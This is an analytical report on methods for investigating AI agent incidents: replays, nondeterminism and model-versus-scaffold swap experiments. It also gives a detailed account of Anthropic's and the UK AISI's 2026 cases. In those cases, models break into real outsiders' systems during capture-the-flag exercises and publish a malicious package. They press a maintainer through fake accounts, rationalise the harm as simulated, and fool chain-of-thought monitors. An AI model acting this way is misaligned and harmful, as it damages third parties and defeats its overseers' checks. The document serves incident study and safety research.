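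These replays stop after one model output. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses the same design to test how a scaffold manages context, because a full rerun can diverge later for reasons unrelated to the edit. When the harm takes several steps to develop, the replay has to continue past that output.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, let it do so in a simulated back office of an online retailer. They restore the state before a chosen step $t$, replace the agent's action $a_t$ with an action $a'$ that another model proposes, and let the original agent continue $k=5$ times. If $R(a)$ is the share of the five continuations that succeed after action $a$ at that step, the score is

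$$R(a')-R(a_t).$$

The second term replays the agent's own action. Without it, a diagnosis would get credit for recoveries that a restart alone would have produced. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points on 62 failures. No model could repair five of those failures. Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not be made at the original cause of the failure. In the previous section's invented team run, changing the reviewer's approval would have saved the database, even though the coder wrote the bad script.

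Pakhomov and Nijkamp list three useful edits besides the placebo: repairing an earlier error, planting a new one, and attributing the same text to a different source. In one experiment they cite, the rate at which the model openly corrected an identical wrong claim changed by 23 to 93 points depending on whether the claim was presented as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory.

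Editing the agent's history does not change its environment. If an earlier error also damaged a file, the repaired history will contradict the file when the agent opens it. To measure the error's full effect, the investigator has to cut the trace before the error and replay from there.

### Why one rerun proves little

In the example, the recorded context produced a deletion 40% of the time. An investigator who changed something irrelevant and reran the agent once would therefore have a 60% chance of seeing no deletion, and might conclude that the change had fixed the problem. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results, replays from that step, and calls any change in the agent's behavior "attributable to the deleted document and to nothing else". That is true only if the replay removes all randomness, because otherwise two unedited reruns can also differ.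 *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) is more careful. It describes an agent that fixed a bug after reading a test file but failed in a replay where it read the documentation instead, and warns that one such pair does not establish what the choice contributed.

An agent's results vary a lot between runs even when nobody changes the model or the scaffold. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. One agent solved 52.9% of its tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. On the 37% of tasks it solved in some attempts but not all, a single rerun could have succeeded or failed.

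Rare behaviour is the hardest to test. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each replay, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ independent replays is $(1-p)^n$. For a 5% rate and 50 replays, this is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%.

| True rate | Chance of no cases in 50 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
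| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when the replays produce no cases. For 50 replays, setting $(1-p)^{50}=0.05$ gives $p=5.8\%$, so the true rate could still be near 6%. The limit is approximately $3/n$ for $n$ replays. Even a rate of 0.1% matters in practice, because an agent that faces the same kind of decision 10,000 times a month would go wrong about ten times.

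Investigators should not count the incident itself as one of the replays. They are examining that run because it went wrong, so including it would bias the failure rate upwards.

Comparing two low rates takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate from a 1% rate at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs about 280 replays of each version. Choosing the edits and the grading rule in advance also helps, because someone who tries twenty irrelevant edits at that significance level should expect about one to look like a cause.

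### Randomness at temperature zero

Replays can differ even at temperature zero, where the serving software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a Qwen model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

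The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In a typical language-model server, the order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which depends on other customers' traffic. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to use the same order for any number of requests, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

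*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed controls the sampling but not these rounding differences, so exact repetition above temperature zero needs both a seed and serving software that prevents them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. A command that the model was almost certain to write should therefore stay the same on a different server. Small differences add up over a long run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times at temperature zero on the same 500 tasks, and its success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

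Temperature zero can also hide the behaviour under investigation. In the earlier example of a model that names the live database about one time in seventeen, replays at temperature zero would almost never show the error. Replays should therefore use the incident's settings. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran its agents at temperature 1.0 to measure their consistency as companies deploy them.

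### When the replay differs from the incident

An environment restored from a snapshot may not behave as it did in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. For each of 24 states, the copies agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when the tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, and restoring it removed every difference. An investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the fault. The test used a fixed program in place of a model, and the final outcome was the same every time, so it doesn't show how often such errors would mislead an investigation.

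Investigators usually can't safely connect a replayed agent to live systems, so they have to supply the tools' replies themselves. Recorded replies work only until the agent does something new, which can happen almost at once. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the agent. By the next step, the actions in the original and edited runs matched in only 28% of pairs.

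After that point, a simulator has to generate the tools' replies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used ten simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same input, so any variation had to come from the model. This is a good way to study a model, but it can hide a tool's role in an incident. In the version of the hotel case with the misleading tool description, a simulator built from that description would reset the test database every time, and the replays would show no harm.

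Simulated replies may also reveal to the model that it is being tested. If the customers have implausible names and every file has the same date, the model may infer that nothing is real, and it could then behave more carefully or less carefully than it did in the incident. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had the opposite problem, because the prompts described real systems as a simulation. Replaying a single output largely avoids revealing the test, because the model receives exactly the recorded text.

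The original model may no longer be available. Vats and Golev (2026) warn in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that default settings, routing and model versions at a hosting service can all change between runs. If the provider has retired the model, an outside investigator can test only its successor. Good behaviour by the successor may reflect newer training, so it is little evidence of how often the old model misbehaved. A firm that runs an open-weight model can save a copy of the weights and serving software, but other operators have to rely on the provider having kept them.

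A replayed history may already contain misconduct, which can make further misconduct more likely. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that inserting unsafe actions into a history makes models more likely to choose unsafe actions, and studies violations that can occur even when the history contains no faulty step. Suppose an agent switched off the approval check at step 12 and deleted the database at step 20. It might delete the database in 80% of replays from step 19 but only 3% of replays from step 11. The 80% figure measures how readily the agent continues misconduct already in its history, so the replays from step 11 are needed to measure how readily it starts.

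Where the investigator cuts the log matters even more when replacing the model. *History Anchors* (2026) points out that the earlier actions in an agent's log may have come from a different model, or from an attacker who forged them. A second model that takes over at step 19 receives the first model's misconduct as if it were its own. For a fair comparison, the second model should start before the first bad step.

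### Crossing models with scaffolds

In a swap experiment, the investigator runs every combination of two or more models and two or more scaffolds several times on the same tasks, with the same starting states, tool permissions and limits. Changing only the model, with one scaffold, would not show whether the difference depends on that scaffold. Two models and two scaffolds give four rates, as in the earlier Shapley example. The interaction is a difference between differences, so its error includes the noise in all four rates. With 100 runs per combination, that example's interaction of 27 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

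The largest such experiment so far is *When Agents Fail*, from October 2026. Zhang and colleagues paired each of four scaffolds (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI) with each of four core models on six benchmarks, and ran each task four times. They analyzed 52,168 runs, including some from additional reference systems and stress tests. The main comparison covers only three of the models because the fourth could not handle images, which two benchmarks require.

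Besides task scores, they measured *valid completion*. A run completes validly if it ends normally and delivers something the benchmark can grade, whether or not the answer is right. To find out whether a particular model and scaffold suit each other, they calculated an *interaction residual*:

$$\Delta_{m,h}=v_{m,h}-v_{m,\cdot}-v_{\cdot,h}+v_{\cdot,\cdot}.$$

Here $v_{m,h}$ is the valid completion rate of model $m$ in scaffold $h$, and a dot means the average over all models or all scaffolds. The residual is the part of the pair's rate that the two averages don't predict. The table gives the rates as percentages, averaged over the six benchmarks, with the residuals in brackets.

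| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 60.6 (−1.2) | 91.7 (+7.9) | 73.0 (−3.4) | 71.9 (−3.3) | 74.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 59.7 (−5.1) | 83.1 (−3.7) | 87.9 (+8.7) | 78.3 (+0.1) | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 79.3 (+6.3) | 90.7 (−4.2) | 82.1 (−5.3) | 89.5 (+3.2) | 85.4 |
| Average | 66.5 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.0 |

For MiniMax in OpenCode, the residual is $91.7-74.3-88.5+79.0=7.9$ points. MiniMax completes fewer runs than the average model and OpenCode completes more than the average scaffold, which together give a predicted completion rate of 83.8%. The pair's actual rate is 91.7%, which is 7.9 points higher. The 95% intervals exclude zero for all but the two smallest residuals.

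A standard analysis of variance on these twelve rates attributes about 57% of the variation to the scaffold, 20% to the model and 23% to the specific pairing of the two. The scaffold therefore mattered most for valid completion among these models and scaffolds.

An average residual can hide large effects on individual benchmarks. Kimi in Codex CLI has a residual of only +0.1 overall, but −17.6 on SWE-bench-45, a set of long software repairs, and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. Which model scores higher can also depend on the scaffold. On SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax 36% to 31% in Codex CLI, but MiniMax won 63% to 32% in OpenCode. An investigator who swapped the models in only one of these scaffolds would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

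Residuals also depend on which models are compared. On SWE-bench-45, Qwen in DeepAgents has a residual of +15.6 in a panel of three models. Adding DeepSeek as a fourth lowers it to +9.1, even though Qwen's runs are unchanged.

The experiment also shows that a common fault in the traces may explain little of a score gap. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work lasting several simulated days, Kimi averaged 70 points out of 100 in OpenCode but 12 in Pi CLI, although 99% of the Pi runs completed validly. In many of the Pi runs, the model announced an action and then made no tool call. Most of the gap must have another cause, because Pi runs with this fault scored less than 1.3 points below those without it.

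Replacing a scaffold changes the prompts, tool formats, memory and retry rules all at once. The investigator has to swap or remove them one at a time to find out which matters.

### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), the model appears to matter more than the scaffold. With the OpenClaw scaffold, the share of tasks fully solved ranged from 4.3% to 21.1% depending on the model, a spread of 16.8 points. Changing the scaffold moved the share by 4.9 points with GPT-5.5 and by 7.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7. The paper concludes that the choice of model produces roughly three times the spread that the choice of scaffold does.

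Each of these figures is the gap between the worst and best results, which tends to grow as more options are compared. The results table lists 14 models in OpenClaw, some much weaker than others, but the scaffold comparisons cover only five scaffolds and three scaffolds. The best five models in OpenClaw are only 7 points apart. The table also includes results that the paper's comparison leaves out. GPT-5.4 solved 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in a simplified version called ALE-Claw and 7.2% in Codex, a range of 13.3 points from changing only the scaffold. It beat Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw but lost to it in ALE-Claw, so these results also depend on which model is paired with which scaffold.

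Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once per task. The scaffolds' success rates differed by only 0 to 8 points for a given model, mostly within the range of chance, while the tokens spent per solved task differed about fortyfold. They also sorted the failures by type. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Qwen 3.6 Plus and the second for MiniMax M2.5:

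| Type of failure | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, such as stopping when stuck | 20, 15 | 15, 16 | 3, 1 |
| Verification, accepting a plausible but wrong solution | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, 8 |
| Out of time | 3, 7 | 5, 10 | 5, 6 |
| Out of turns | 1, 8 | no turn limit | 6, 6 |

Vats and Golev conclude that each scaffold has its own "fingerprint" of failures, which stays much the same when the model changes. The evidence is good for OpenHands. With both models, it has few reasoning failures and accounts for all the verification failures. The evidence is weaker for Goose and OpenCode, which have similar numbers of reasoning failures. Goose also ran out of turns once with one model and eight times with the other.

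The three studies are compatible because they measure different things with different ranges of models. Sun and colleagues count fully solved tasks, many of which require expert knowledge that a scaffold can't supply, and they compare models of very unequal ability. Vats and Golev chose two models of similar strength, so neither the model nor the scaffold changed the success rate much, but the scaffold still affected how runs failed. Valid completion in *When Agents Fail* depends heavily on whether the model and the scaffold can exchange instructions reliably. A scaffold can also greatly affect task success if it handles the task's main difficulty. On LOCA-Bench, for example, MiniMax solved 87% of tasks in Codex CLI and 13% in Pi CLI.

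These results don't show whether the model or the scaffold matters more in general. An agent that stops when stuck usually does no harm, but one that presents a wrong result as finished may. For incidents, how an agent fails is therefore often more important than how often it fails, though none of the three studies measured harm.

### From averages to one incident

An average across tasks can mislead an investigator about a single incident, because the incident may belong to a small group of tasks where the usual pattern reverses, as it does for Kimi in Codex CLI. Even if the model accounted for three times as much variation as the scaffold across all of an operator's tasks, the scaffold could still have caused the incident. In run A of the hotel case, the scaffold's parser caused the whole loss by cutting off everything after the hyphen in `bookings-test`. A benchmark with no hyphenated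 database names would show no effect from that bug.

Replays and swaps are much more informative when they start from the incident's own context. In run A, the model would nearly always write the correct command when replayed on the recorded text, and a different scaffold would pass that command on without changing the test database's name. In run B, where the model named the live database despite the warning, the investigator could send the same context to other models to see whether they make the same mistake.

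Even these rates only describe what tends to happen in that situation. If swapping in a correct parser lowers the chance of deletion from 40% to 30%, at least a quarter of the deletions would not have happened without the faulty parser. But only a trace that records the command before and after parsing can show whether the parser changed it in the actual incident.

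## Why did Anthropic change its account of its 2026 incidents?

Anthropic investigated its own models' break-ins using replays and component swaps, and revised its account of their causes within six weeks. All four incidents began in *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompts wrongly told the models they had no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

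| Model | What it did | What else went wrong in the exercise | How its reasoning described the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | The command for giving up did not work | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Downloaded a real company's user records and, in one run, deleted an account | The fictional target had nearly the same name as the company | Real, but part of the exercise |
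| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The exercise contained logins that led to the real internet | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into one outside system | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped |

### From July to September

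On July 30, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models were told to attack something in the exercises, and the prompts gave them reason to think everything they found was simulated. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so a realistic target alone would not have been a clear warning. None of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and the newest had stopped when it recognized a real company.

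"Harness" was a loose word for these faults, because the open connection was part of the environment and the false statement was in the operator prompt. Only the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, involved a clear fault in the scaffold. Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed. It tried seven more times before the run ended.

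By August 31, Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) named the alignment problems *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still considered the configuration error the proximate cause, but it now also identified a cause in the model. It withdrew its earlier claims about what Claude believed because they rested only on what Claude had said.

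Many of the facts were already in the July report. It described how Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" and then decided it was in a simulation. Anthropic also conceded in the report that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. But it had not yet tested whether the model's stated reasons explained its actions.

### What the models wrote

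In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1% of actions. It treated the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%. Three cases are 1% of about 300, so these figures seem to cover only part of a transcript with about 1,880 actions. Anthropic then showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. These instances labelled 79% of the outputs as real.

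The gap is large, but the two conditions differ in more than one way. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model volunteered its comments. This cannot explain most of the gap, because even when the original model took a position on an output, it called fewer than 2% real. The more serious difference is context. The original model had read the operator's statement that there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to discount signs that an output was real. The separate instances saw each output without that statement or the rest of the preceding context.

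But the discount should shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, and each output is just 1.1 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After 100 independent outputs, the odds are

$$\frac{1.1^{100}}{999}\approx 13.8$$

to 1 that the surroundings are real. Actual outputs are not independent, since a good simulation would fake many of them at once. Even so, the operator's statement should have counted for less as the run went on, and Mythos 5 did the reverse. When real security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Giving the separate instances the operator's prompt as well would show how much of the gap came from the model's own history.

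The internal research model's mistake is easier to defend. It used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it had reached was real, and some results suggested a simulation, such as replies that seemed too fast for a real network. In its chain of thought, the model classed 31% of the evidence as real, while separate instances classed 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated.

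### Can a chain of thought explain an action?

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps are causally relevant, meaning that changing them would change the conclusion, and it is complete, meaning that it leaves out no critical cause.

Models' written reasoning often doesn't reflect how they reached their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models relied on planted hints, they mentioned them less than 20% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes failures outside this artificial test, including models that answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison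 of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training than on size. An investigator therefore can't use one model's rate to judge another model's transcript.

A chain of thought can also be a faithful record of bad reasoning. In tests with sources it opposed, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its reasoning chains that the source was misinformation before departing from it, according to *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026). GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. Claude's reasoning gives an investigator more to read, but the argument may be persuasive enough to mislead.

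Automated monitors have the same weakness. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found cases in which a small monitoring model correctly flagged an answer when shown only that answer, but approved it after also reading the chain of thought. The Anthropic monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Investigators could guard against this by judging the actions and tool results before reading the model's reasons.

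Anthropic's training may have made its models' reasoning less reliable as evidence. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the most recent of these errors affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an earlier Mythos model. An early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for the fourth incident, in which 87% of the reasoning blocks described the attacks as aimed at parts of the exercise.

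### What the models answered

Anthropic also cut the transcripts at many points and asked the models about their situation. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

Anthropic attributes this decline to bias from the accumulating context. But compaction had twice replaced older parts of that context with a summary, so not all of it was the model's own work. Admissions fell to nearly zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. Some of the change in the model's answers may therefore have come from what the summaries kept or left out. Investigators could test this by swapping the summaries and asking the model again.

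Mythos 5's admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. So its answers depended on both the evidence and who it was told would read them. The private answers weren't necessarily the honest ones, because offering privacy also hints that there is something to confess. Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

Mythos 5's contradictions are more informative. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted the admission and asserted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when challenged, without any new evidence about the target.

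Leading questions produced some of the other admissions. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorized to enter the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had authorized it and whether the authorization covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. The internal research model always conceded at least some bias after a question that described exactly how it had treated the evidence unequally. These answers show that the models could recognize the problem when someone pointed it out, but not that they had recognized it during the attack.

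### What changed the models' actions

The edited replays provide better evidence about causes because they measure what a model does. In one set, Anthropic returned to the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and added signs that the systems were real, such as certificate details. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the intended environment stayed at about 45%. By the first test in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the model's remarks about reality had little effect on its actions.

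However, when Anthropic inserted a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model went ahead when harm was possible but stopped when it was certain, which is close to the ordinary meaning of recklessness and counts against the July explanation that it had made an honest mistake.

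The stated view of whether the environment was real mattered much more for the internal research model. Anthropic replayed the point at which the model had recognized a real company, adding different sentences to the start of its reasoning. The model stopped in every replay where the added sentence said the environment was real, and in none where it said the environment was simulated. It stopped in 14% of replays with a neutral sentence and 5.5% with no added sentence, so inserting text may itself have had a small effect.

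In July, Anthropic presented this model's decision to stop as a reason for optimism that newer models behave better. The 5.5% figure undermines that reason, because the model usually continued through the next ten actions from the same point. It might still have stopped later. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the decisions were closely linked, a model that continued once might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

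Prohibiting access changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. The model already described the company as real, and adding a record of the company's years in business barely changed how often the model acted against it (67%, compared with 69% without the record). When the company's system displayed a banner prohibiting access, the rate fell to 23%.

All these replays started late in the runs, so the recorded history may have led to some of the misconduct. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs.

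### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined activations for signs that the models' statements differed from their internal state. One tool, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, activations associated with words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The other tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, turns activations into a descriptive paragraph. In 44 of 234 actions for which the model had written that the environment was simulated, this tool gave a signal that it was real.

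These autoencoders can produce false details, and the 44 cases have no matched control like the one for the template lens. Some descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions mentioned "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this phrase may only describe the visible text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The company considers the interpretability results inconclusive on their own, and the finding of misalignment would stand without them.

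Anthropic writes that it trusts the models' chains of thought and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a reasonable basis for looking at them first, but the edited replays deserve more weight in deciding what caused an action, especially since the July mistake came from relying on what the models wrote.

### What changing one layer did

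The table brings together the changes to separate layers. Most of the results concern only one of the models.

| Layer | Change | Model concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Isolate the network as intended | All four | The incidents would not have happened, in Anthropic's judgment |
| Instructions | Reminder to stay within the exercise, as the latest message | Mythos 5 | 90% of replays stopped at once, compared with none without it |
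| Instructions | Same reminder, three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | 40% stopped |
| Instructions | Explicit note prohibiting access | Opus 4.7 | Action against the real company fell from 69% to 0% |
| Operator prompt and scaffold | A command for abandoning the task without penalty | Internal research model | 100% gave up within four turns of losing the target; 40% within ten turns of the later debate about reality |
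| Scaffold | Claude Code's automatic check on each action | Mythos 5; Opus 4.7; internal research model | The check would have denied 66%, 55% and 7% of actions |
| Model | Newer model in a simulated replication | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, compared with Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% |
| Model | Newer model takes over at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, compared with Mythos 5 | About 100% and 85% did not proceed, compared with 23% |

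Network isolation is the only change with a nearly certain effect, and the only one that didn't need an experiment, because it would have stopped the models from reaching outsiders however they behaved.

The reminder's effect faded quickly. The published rates are all multiples of 5%, so Anthropic may have run only 20 replays of each version. Even then, the fall from 90% to 40% is too large to be chance, but the rates after one, two and three turns (55%, 45% and 40%) are hard to tell apart. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The fading is a reason to doubt this, since an opening prompt would have had to keep working for hundreds of turns. But the prompt would also have applied before the first wrong step, when there was no momentum to overcome. Anthropic now advises testers to write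 limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement of fact can turn out to be false.

The option to abandon the task worked for the internal research model, and the fourth incident shows what can happen when such an option fails. Neither result shows what Mythos 5 would have done if it had been given that option.

The replication measures a broader kind of misconduct than the break-ins, including faking an identity and deceiving a person. An automated auditor also tried to provoke this misconduct, so the absolute rates are probably too high. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the view that something in its surroundings was fake, and in the replication this was true. The rates did not fall consistently with each new model. Opus 4.7 acted harmfully in only 22% of runs, but it had attacked a real company in four runs of its own exercise, so a low rate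 in one scenario is limited reassurance about another.

### Which attribution is right?

The first argument for an operational failure is the but-for test. If the network had been isolated, no outsider would have been harmed, however badly the models behaved. The operators had also given the models a false description of their surroundings, set no limits and, in one case, left a model without a working way to stop. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written before Anthropic published its experiments, McKerchar concluded from both the July disclosure and OpenAI's earlier one that containment was the central problem.

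The case for a model failure is that the same faults did not force the models to act as they did. Mythos 5 could recognize most of the evidence when it saw each piece separately, and Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. Newer models given Mythos 5's own history usually declined to continue. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a separate UK government test. A misconfigured network cannot explain those actions, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

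The earlier Shapley calculation shows why both sides are partly right. A rough illustration uses the replication's 82% as the harm rate for Mythos 5 with an open connection and 33% for Mythos 5.1, and assumes zero for either model on an isolated network. The connection's share of the 82 points is then $(33+82)/2=57.5$, and the model's is $(0+49)/2=24.5$. If Mythos 5 is instead compared with a model that never does harm, the connection and the model each account for 41 points. The connection's share is always at least half, because the model's faults alone harm no outsider on an isolated network.

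Those shares divide the harm to outsiders between the causes. An alignment assessment has to establish how dangerous the model would be behind some other weak barrier, and the shares don't measure that. The phrase "closer to" in July's account treated the operational and model explanations as alternatives. September's account, in which a configuration error exposed a second failure in the model, fits the evidence better. Among these incidents, the operational explanation is strongest for Opus 4.6, which tried to give up eight times, and the evidence against the model is strongest for Mythos 5.

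### No single training cause

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Classifiers flagged mild forms, such as finding a loophole in a rule, in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for several models. The rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding the behaviour. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings in those episodes were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

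Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and its choice of which to release probably made matters worse. Training for the first version included some exercises designed to teach the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Training for the second left these out and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version more usable, and the company released it despite slightly worse alignment results. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from a midpoint of Mythos 5's run with a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model had an average score of 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

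Mythos 5 stood out in some tests but not in others. It was far worse than any other model in the capture-the-flag replication, but its average score for biased reasoning was slightly better than those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In a test of attempts to escape a restricted environment, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in its text, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%). A cause specific to Mythos 5's training would therefore explain only part of the problem.

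### Anthropic as its own judge

Anthropic had an interest in both accounts. The July account described an operational failure, which was easier to repair and less damaging to its products than a misaligned model. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the August statement, accepts that the set-up contributed but suspects the company of minimizing what happened and of "doing some motivated reasoning" itself. The September report was much more critical of Mythos 5, but it also said that the newest models do better, which was a commercially welcome message. Irregular, which had built the exercises, also had a stake in how much blame fell on the environment. It told Axios in July that its own investigation was still under way.

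Language models did much of the grading, and Anthropic's staff could not check every verdict. The company considers the comparisons between conditions more reliable than the absolute rates. This is sensible, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will often err in the same direction in both conditions. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Outsiders can check the company's reading of the worst incident because it has published the Mythos 5 transcript. They can check the other three only with the kind of access Anthropic has agreed to give METR.

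## What have outside investigators found, and what access did they need?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, ran the test in which Mythos 5 also misbehaved. In July 2026, it gave seven models capture-the-flag exercises on two simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. It used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who decides what goes into it, to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no harm from any of the runs.

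Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions came from one sustained attack, so they were not separate incidents. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Some of those later runs might have stayed within bounds without that help.

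### Deliberate access and unstated limits

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools. It had also switched off the providers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. An accidental connection was therefore not a cause, but other features of the test could have contributed.

One was a fault in some of the task prompts, which put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs with such a prompt. (These are not the same 10 runs as those with actions on the internet.) UK AISI accepts that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions, but notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

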